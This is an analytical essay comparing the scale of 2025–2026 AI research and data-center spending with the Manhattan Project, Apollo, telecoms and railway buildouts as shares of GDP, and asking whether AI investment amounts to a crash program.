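Frontier AI developers probably don't use most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that data centers worldwide were running the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the total. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the share under half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, programs for biology and robotics, and the systems that choose posts for Instagram feeds, among other things.

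The best figure for one developer's research spending comes from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron (2026) first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, of which about $19 billion went on research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. Research and development alone cost more than the company's revenue, which Stan (2026) puts at $13 billion in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

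That $19 billion was 0.06% of US GDP, or about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. After adjusting only for inflation, it was about 1.4 times what the project spent in 1944 and 60% of what it spent over all five years.

The Los Alamos laboratory cost $74 million from its opening in the spring of 1943 to the end of 1945, or about $27 million a year. That was 0.012% of GDP, equivalent to $3.7 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's research cost five times as much. Other sites also did research for the bomb, and including the $70 million in the project's separate research and development account reduces the ratio to nearly three.

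Comparing OpenAI with Los Alamos alone makes AI spending look relatively larger than it is. Los Alamos received its uranium and plutonium from Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the cost of making them is counted under those sites. Computing power plays a similar role for an AI developer, as an expensive input its scientists can't work without, but OpenAI rents it and includes the rent in its research costs. If that input is counted on both sides, OpenAI has to be compared with most of the Manhattan Project, and its spending is clearly smaller.

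#### The price of a training run

Picturing AI development as one enormous training run, as people often do, makes it easy to overestimate the cost. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the computation used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations.

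Berg and Ho's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost:

1. A dollar spent on H100 chips buys about 22 billion operations per second.
2. Chips in a training run achieve about 40% of their maximum speed.
3. If the chips last four years, each dollar buys about 1.1 × 10^18 operations in total.
4. At that rate, 10^26 operations use up about $90 million of chips.
5. Berg and Ho assume that hardware is 80% of the cost, which makes the total about $110 million.

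Los Alamos cost about $1 billion in 2024 dollars, so a training run of this size costs about a tenth as much. Renting the chips at market prices would perhaps double the cost of the run, to about a fifth of the cost of Los Alamos.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the limit covers both the first stage of training and the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do useful work. A reply to that post fairly objects that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports that many of the models were far below the limit.

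If a successful training run costs around $100 million and OpenAI spends $19 billion a year on research, final runs are probably a small part of that spending. OpenAI may train on a larger scale than Anthropic, but even ten runs at ten times the cost would account for only about half of the $19 billion. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts, data and high salaries. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on things other than final assembly.

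#### Could one developer catch up?

OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its research budget grew at the same rate, it would reach about $59 billion, or 0.19% of GDP, which is less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. This estimate is generous because spending on salaries has probably grown more slowly than spending on computing.

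Anthropic's spending gives a similar upper limit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for July to September. A full year at that rate would be $70 billion, or 0.22% of GDP, including the costs of serving customers, selling to them and $2 billion of charges for charitable donations. Computing and infrastructure made up nearly $10 billion of the quarter's costs, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on them in all of 2023.

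The gap might close in 2027. If OpenAI's computing bill tripled again, to $150 billion, it would be a larger share of the US economy than the Manhattan Project was in its peak year. If the bill grew to two and a half times its current size, it would fall slightly short. Epoch AI infers that rate of growth for OpenAI's power capacity from the company's own plans. In either case, some of the computing would still serve customers.

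Research at all five leading developers may already be about as large, as a share of GDP, as the Manhattan Project was. If they account for a little under half of US AI investment and put 56% of that toward research, as OpenAI did with its spending in 2025, their research would come to between 0.4% and 0.5% of GDP. This is a guess based on another guess, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much computing their AI laboratories use. Still, it suggests that spending on AI development is of the same order of magnitude as spending on the bomb, which is a much weaker claim than the hyperscalers' budgets would suggest.

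Developers also earn back part of what they spend, which the Army never did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money. That is a third of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. It is a good measure of what investors would have lost if the company failed tomorrow, but it understates the effort, because customers' money also buys chips and engineers. Anthropic has also promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 2.8% of this year's GDP, but the percentage means very little because the contracts cover many years.

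### Forty-four Manhattan Projects?

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, a 44-fold difference. The article's broad conclusion is right, but its comparison has four faults.

- The AI total covers more than a decade, while the Army spent nearly all of its money in four years.
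- It includes investment from the whole world, and the other side of the comparison is one program in one country.
- It adjusts for inflation but ignores the growth of the economy. The $36 billion is what you get by multiplying $2 billion by the rise in consumer prices since 1944.
- It counts purchases of companies and shares. The article takes its figures from Reuters and Stanford University's AI Index, whose measure of corporate investment includes mergers and public offerings. When one company buys another for $10 billion, the money moves from the buyer to the sellers without anyone having built anything.

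Correcting the first three faults changes the answer, making the Manhattan Project the larger effort relative to the economy. AI investment of $1.6 trillion over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024 averages about $133 billion a year, or 0.15% of average world output of around $89 trillion. The Manhattan Project averaged 0.21% of US GDP. Dividing AI investment by US GDP instead gives 0.6%, three times the project's average, but this counts other countries' investment as American.

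On a like-for-like comparison, the ratio of AI spending to Manhattan Project spending falls from 44 to between 0.7 and 3, and excluding mergers would lower it further. AI looks small here mainly because the average includes the years before the boom, when companies spent very little on it. The best evidence that AI is now larger is what companies are building in 2026, but a total going back to 2013 obscures this construction.

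TechRadar also mentions a forecast that AI spending could reach $2.5 trillion this year. Epoch AI's figure for worldwide capital expenditure is less than half of that, so the forecast must include a lot besides data centers and their equipment.

### Apollo, telecoms and the railways

The Manhattan Project is a fairly modest yardstick. Other large American building efforts took as much of GDP or more in their busiest years:

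| Effort | Peak year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.42% |
| All of NASA | 1966 | 0.8% |
| Telecoms companies | 2000 | 1.2% |
| AI investment | 2026, still rising | 1.5–1.9% |
| Railways | 1882 | 3–5% |

**Apollo** matched the Manhattan Project at its peak, with spending of 0.4% of GDP. NASA as a whole spent twice that, 0.8% by Berg and Ho's estimate, because it had many other programs. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA only $4.5 billion in 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If that $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, NASA's total was 0.6%. But NASA paid out about $5.9 billion that year, and the $4.5 billion probably leaves out some construction and staff costs, so 0.8% is the better figure.

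Berg and Ho used NASA's share, equal to $244 billion a year, as the budget for their hypothetical national AI project. Private companies are already investing at least twice that in the United States, although the money is split among competing firms.

Estimates of Apollo's cost in today's dollars vary widely. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts it at just over $300 billion in total and about $42 billion in the peak year. The Congressional Research Service's total of $98 billion in 2008 dollars would be about $150 billion now by the GDP price index. Dreier probably includes more of the supporting work and uses an index that rises faster. US AI investment this year is more than ten times Dreier's peak-year figure, but as a share of GDP it is only about four times Apollo's. The two ratios differ because adjusting only for inflation ignores how much the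 economy has grown, which also makes the Manhattan Project look smaller.

**Telecoms** is a closer match, because private companies were building ahead of expected demand. American telecoms companies spent about $120 billion on networks in 2000, or about 1.2% of that year's $10.3 trillion GDP. Apricitas describes the AI boom as "dwarfing" the peak of the broadband buildout, but its figure for AI, 3.5% of GDP, includes all software. AI spending on data centers and their equipment alone is between 1.3 and 1.6 times as large as telecoms spending was, a difference I doubt most people would describe as "dwarfing".

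**Railway** spending was larger still. Companies laid about 11,600 miles of new American track in 1882. At $30,000 to $50,000 a mile, this cost $350 million to $580 million, or roughly 3% to 5% of a GDP of about $12 billion. Economic statistics from the 1880s are poor and the cost per mile is uncertain, but plausible estimates are unlikely to put the share below AI's current level. AI spending would have to roughly double as a share of GDP to match the railways.

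### How long the equipment lasts

Much of what railway companies built in 1882 was still useful decades later. Some of the Manhattan Project's plants also had long lives. Hanford's first reactor started in 1944 and shut down for good in 1968, and K-25 enriched uranium until 1964. But almost all the magnets at Y-12, which cost nearly as much as K-25, were switched off by the end of 1946, and S-50 closed in September 1945 after less than a year. About a quarter of the project's money therefore went on two plants that enriched uranium for three years or less.

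AI equipment ages faster than K-25 did. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending goes to equipment it expects to use for only six years.

A chip can also become uneconomical while it still works. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a dollar buys nearly five times as much computing power after six years, and an old chip may no longer be worth the electricity and floor space it uses.

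If the four hyperscalers divide their $730 billion the way Alphabet does, about $475 billion of it buys equipment with a six-year life. Replacing that equipment as it wears out would cost $79 billion a year, which is 0.25% of GDP, or 60% of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. This spending would add capacity only to the extent that better chips were available for the same money.

This year's effort is just as large even though the chips have short lives, because the companies have to pay for them however long they last. But the short lives make the spending harder to stop. The Army cut its spending by more than two-thirds between 1944 and 1946 and still had reactors that could make plutonium for another twenty years. If the hyperscalers made a similar cut, they would keep the buildings and power connections, but most of the computers they bought in 2026 would be due for replacement by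 about 2032.

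## Does spending on this scale make AI a crash program?

AI is only partly a *crash program*. Companies are building it very quickly, spending a larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did, and tolerating a lot of waste. But a crash program also has a single goal to reach as early as possible and first claim on scarce resources. AI companies have no agreed end goal, nobody directs them as a group, and they need paying customers.

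### When money was not enough

Federal energy research is a warning against judging a program by its budget. From 1975 to 1980, in response to the oil crises, the US government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service, that matched Apollo's yearly average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", yet people generally regard it as less successful than Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

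Besides funding, the Congressional Research Service compares the three programs by how threatened the country felt, how clear the goal was and who the customer was. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the moon and bring them home. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including a wider mix of fuels, commercial success and a cleaner environment. The government was the customer for bombs and moon rockets, but new energy technology needed private buyers, who had less reason to want it once oil prices fell in the 1980s.

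In 2009 a House bill proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven goals, from cheaper alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion. Despite the name, the House voted it down as an amendment, 172 to 256.

By 2013, Wellerstein was seeing calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes including cancer, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He argues that the name should mean much more than a big government investment. He considers secrecy the overriding feature of the original project, and says it kept Congress out and let the purpose shift from deterring a German bomb to using one on Japan. He would want another such project only to meet a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed to be.

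Secrecy can't be essential to a crash program, because Apollo did without it. But Wellerstein is right that the label implies more than a large budget. Five other marks are easier to test:

| Mark | Manhattan Project | AI investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One defined goal | A working bomb | Many products, and no agreed test of success |
| A single authority | Groves | Competing companies |
| First claim on resources | Government priority orders | Whatever the companies can outbid others for |
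| Indifference to cost | Almost complete | High tolerance, while investors agree |
| A government customer | The only customer | Mostly businesses and consumers |

### How AI does on each mark

Several AI developers have the goal of building artificial general intelligence, but researchers disagree about how to recognize it. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, contrasts this with the Trinity test, after which everyone on the bomb project knew they had succeeded. AI has improved enormously since the paper was written, but it still has no equivalent test. Companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to develop more advanced models.

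Martin and Halina also argued that a crash program in AI would be much riskier than the Manhattan Project, because physicists had worked out the hard science before 1942, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. That objection is weaker now. Developers still lack a theory of intelligence, but they have found that models improve fairly reliably with more computing power, which money can buy.

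Groves ran the bomb project under a small group of senior officials. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) points out that in AI, the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release a model. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice president and the Treasury secretary will also be members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But the companies still own the computers and decide what to build with them.

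Martin and Halina see one real similarity between AI and the bomb, which is that the people who build a technology may have little say in how it is used. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of Chicago physicists urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but failed to persuade it. Even this similarity is incomplete so far, because AI companies own what they make, while the physicists had no ownership of the bomb.

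**First claim on resources.** The Army could have its orders filled before other buyers' orders, while AI companies have to outbid their rivals and sometimes wait anyway, as Microsoft did for computing capacity this year. The Defense Production Act gives the government a similar power today, and Berg and Ho note that it used the law more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The war also let the government bring together nearly all the relevant scientists, whereas AI's leading researchers work for competing firms.

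Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money and wrote that no single AI project came near it. The Abilene data center alone now costs $31.2 billion. They expected that only a wealthy state would pay for something so large, and probably only in wartime. They cited the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress canceled in peacetime, in 1993, after its cost reached $12 billion. Private companies have been more willing to spend than Congress was, but they expect a return.

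**Customer.** AI companies must sell what their data centers produce, so like the energy programs, they depend on commercial demand. Their task is easier because they already have customers, while some of the energy technologies never had any.

The Congressional Research Service's remaining criterion is the sense of threat. Martin and Halina thought no worry about AI could match the fear of a Nazi bomb. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says the country is in a race it intends to win, but most of the companies' urgency comes from fear of losing the market to each other. This threat is economic, like the one behind energy research, though it has led to far more spending.

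### A commercial race at wartime speed

Setting most of these differences aside, one could call AI a crash program because the companies are in a hurry. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its first Colossus data center in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

At least five AI developers also duplicate each other's work by training broadly similar models. This makes it more likely that one of them succeeds early, even if it looks wasteful. The Army tried several ways of making bomb material for the same reason. OpenAI and three of the four largest hyperscalers also spend more than their businesses bring in.

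This is a reasonable case, but it leaves out that a single authority can combine duplicated work. Groves's managers could link three rival uranium plants into one chain in 1945 because the Army owned them all. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best methods from each other, so each pays to discover things the other already knows. Only some of this duplication protects against failure.

AI spending also depends on shareholders, who can sell, lenders, who can charge more, and customers, who can cancel. If enough of them did, the companies would have to cut their orders within months, even if their researchers were close to a breakthrough. The Army, by contrast, could have finished K-25 even if no one had ever wanted to buy enriched uranium.

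Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It grew piecemeal, began in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work at large scale, and people argued for years about who should control it. The grid resembles AI in ownership and customers much more than the bomb does, but the comparison makes AI's pace sound slower than it is. AI investment in 2026 is closer to a commercial race run at something like the speed of a crash program.

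### What would a national project look like?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho worked out what an actual "AI Manhattan Project" could achieve. They assumed that the US government would start it, combine the private sector's AI resources, and invest about the same share of GDP as it spent on the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks. That share is 0.4% to 0.8%, or $122 billion to $244 billion a year.

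They then asked how large a model the project could train by the end of 2027. At the upper budget, the calculation goes like this:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. A dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year. At full speed, all the chips together perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
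3. In practice, chips in a training run reach about 40% of their maximum speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles their output. The effective rate is about 1.4 × 10^22.
4. Running for 100 days at that rate gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The lower budget would give half as many, about 0.6 × 10^29.

Berg and Ho also made an estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers and assuming that the project could use most of those chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. At the chip speeds used in the first method, the total would be closer to 1.9 × 10^29. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

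The project seemed able to get enough electricity. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that enough generators would cost about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have the project's orders filled first.

Time is a more serious problem. Developers normally run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and each has to finish before they can learn from it. More money can't shorten this process much, and going from today's models to one hundreds of times larger would take a lot of experimentation. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. They don't recommend a national project or predict that one will happen.

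### Why pooling would now matter more than money

Private AI investment in the United States already well exceeds Berg and Ho's upper budget. Companies have therefore met the spending condition without the government, but nobody has met the other two conditions.

Adding $122 billion of public money would raise US AI investment by only 20% to 25%. The real gain in computing power would be smaller, because chips and memory are already scarce and another large buyer would push prices up.

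Combining existing computing power would do much more. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four to five times as much, even with no extra investment. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would move progress forward by roughly a year.

Newer figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If 70% of the world total was in the United States, pooling all US computing power would have given OpenAI five to seven times as much as it had.

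US AI investment buys far more computing power than single training runs use. By Berg and Ho's formula, the hardware from this year's investment could perform 0.8 to 0.9 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, almost half as many as their national project's training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than one two-thousandth of the national project's run. The chips' owners also use them for many other things.

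Public money could still make a big difference to one developer. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing this year, so an extra $122 billion would more than triple that budget. But chips are in short supply, so many of the ones OpenAI bought with the money would otherwise have gone to its rivals, and the effect would be mostly the same as pooling.

The multiplier leaves out some drawbacks of pooling chips. Chips in a training run can't serve customers at the same time, so the companies would lose revenue that helps pay for the next data center, and the government would presumably have to compensate them. Even under one owner, the chips would still be spread over many sites, and no existing site comes close to having the power that the national project's run would need. Developers can split a run between sites, but that is harder than running it in one place. A fivefold gain is therefore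 closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### What has the government actually funded?

In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The closest thing to such a program so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, and it had no defined budget at the start.

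The main sums since then are tiny beside the Manhattan Project's peak-year share, which would be $134 billion of this year's GDP:

| Money for the Genesis Mission | Amount | Compared with $134 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Call for research projects | $293 million | 0.2% |
| Investments announced in December 2025 | $320 million | 0.2% |
| Ceiling in the Senate's draft 2027 bill | $468 million | 0.3% |
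| Request for a new AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 0.9% |
| Industry contributions, such as computing and access to models | $2.5 billion | 1.9% |
| Pledges by about 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | 3.7% |

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, reported the first two amounts. The others come from *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Some of the amounts may overlap, so they can't safely be added up, and the larger pledges may cover several years. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, the four largest hyperscalers would spend that much in just over two days.

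Much of this isn't new money either. The White House's science adviser told Congress that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The $1.2 billion request shows a similar pattern. The money would have come from unspent infrastructure funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The same budget proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request and have yet to pass a 2027 budget for the mission. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who directs the mission, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds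 to it. But he told Wilkinson that funding limits what the mission can achieve.

The Genesis Mission would not be a crash program even with a far larger budget. It aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7% growth a year, and productivity in science is hard to measure. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards in fields such as nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion. The largest is worth $60 million over three years. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

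Spreading grants over hundreds of teams is a sensible way to find out where AI helps science, but it is nearly the opposite of what Groves did. It resembles the energy research of the 1970s more than the bomb project. The mission also isn't trying to acquire artificial general intelligence, which was the commission's whole proposal.

### Do past megaprojects set a ceiling?

Forecasters have used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate how much anyone would ever spend on AI. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimated when it might become affordable to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take, then when someone would be able and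 willing to pay for it.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* sets out Ajeya Cotra's assumptions about spending on AI training. She assumes that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years, reaching about $180 billion in 2040. Growth would then slow until the cost reached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

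The page's author thought $1 billion was too high for 2025. Berg and Ho put the largest training run by mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10^26 operations. At the rough price worked out earlier, $110 million per 10^26 operations, that run would cost $440 million, or perhaps twice as much at rental prices. Cotra's guess, made five years earlier, was a little high but much closer than one might expect.

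Cotra applied her cap of 1% of GDP to a single training run, not to the whole industry's spending, which has already passed that level in the US. One percent of GDP is now $320 billion, hundreds of times the estimated cost of Grok 3's training run.

A training run that reached Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, or $320 billion, would require far more than 1% of GDP in investment. If equipment lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up only about 7% of its value, so a developer would need about $4.7 trillion of equipment, or 15% of GDP, to reach the cap. Even Berg and Ho's three-year national project, with $732 billion of equipment, would use up only about $50 billion of it in its big run. If there is a limit on what a country will invest, it will probably stop the growth of training runs long before they cost 1% of GDP.

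In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* section of Situational Awareness that the rental price of a training run understates what a developer has to spend. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest data centers for just three months, so the developer has to pay for the whole data center, which it will also need for experiments and failed runs. He called the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP "surprisingly small" and didn't treat it as a limit on AI investment, which he assumed would double worldwide every year.

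His projections for 2026 have held up well:

| | Projected in 2024 | Actual, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment | About $500 billion | Close to $1 trillion |
| Power of the largest site | About 1 gigawatt | 0.95 gigawatts |
| Cost of one of the largest sites | Tens of billions of dollars | $31.2 billion |
| Power for AI worldwide, as a share of US electricity | 5% | About 3.6–5% |

The last figure assumes that 70% of AI's electricity use is in the United States, where AI uses 2.5% to 3.6% of the supply. Aschenbrenner was about right on the physical scale but greatly underestimated the spending. Part of the difference is probably equipment that companies have bought but not yet switched on, and part is higher prices.

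Revenue has not kept up in the same way, at least at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner extended OpenAI's early trend of sales doubling every six months, starting from a yearly rate of $10 billion at the start of 2025. That would have produced about $22 billion over the year, but OpenAI took in $13 billion.

Aschenbrenner's later projections are much harder to believe. He projects that investment will reach $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion, a quarter of this year's US GDP, in 2030. Wall Street analysts expect spending by the four largest hyperscalers to level off at little more than $1 trillion a year. His best precedent for private spending is British railway investment in the 1840s, which came to about 40% of one year's GDP over ten years, an average of 4% a year. The same share of today's US economy would be $1.3 trillion a year. Most of his examples of countries spending much more than that are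 from governments at war.

The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP was what one weapon cost a government that was already spending more than 40% of GDP, mostly on the war. It wasn't a limit, and Groves could probably have had more if he had needed it. AI companies have to earn or borrow what they spend, so their revenue and their lenders' willingness to keep lending are a better guide to how much they can spend.
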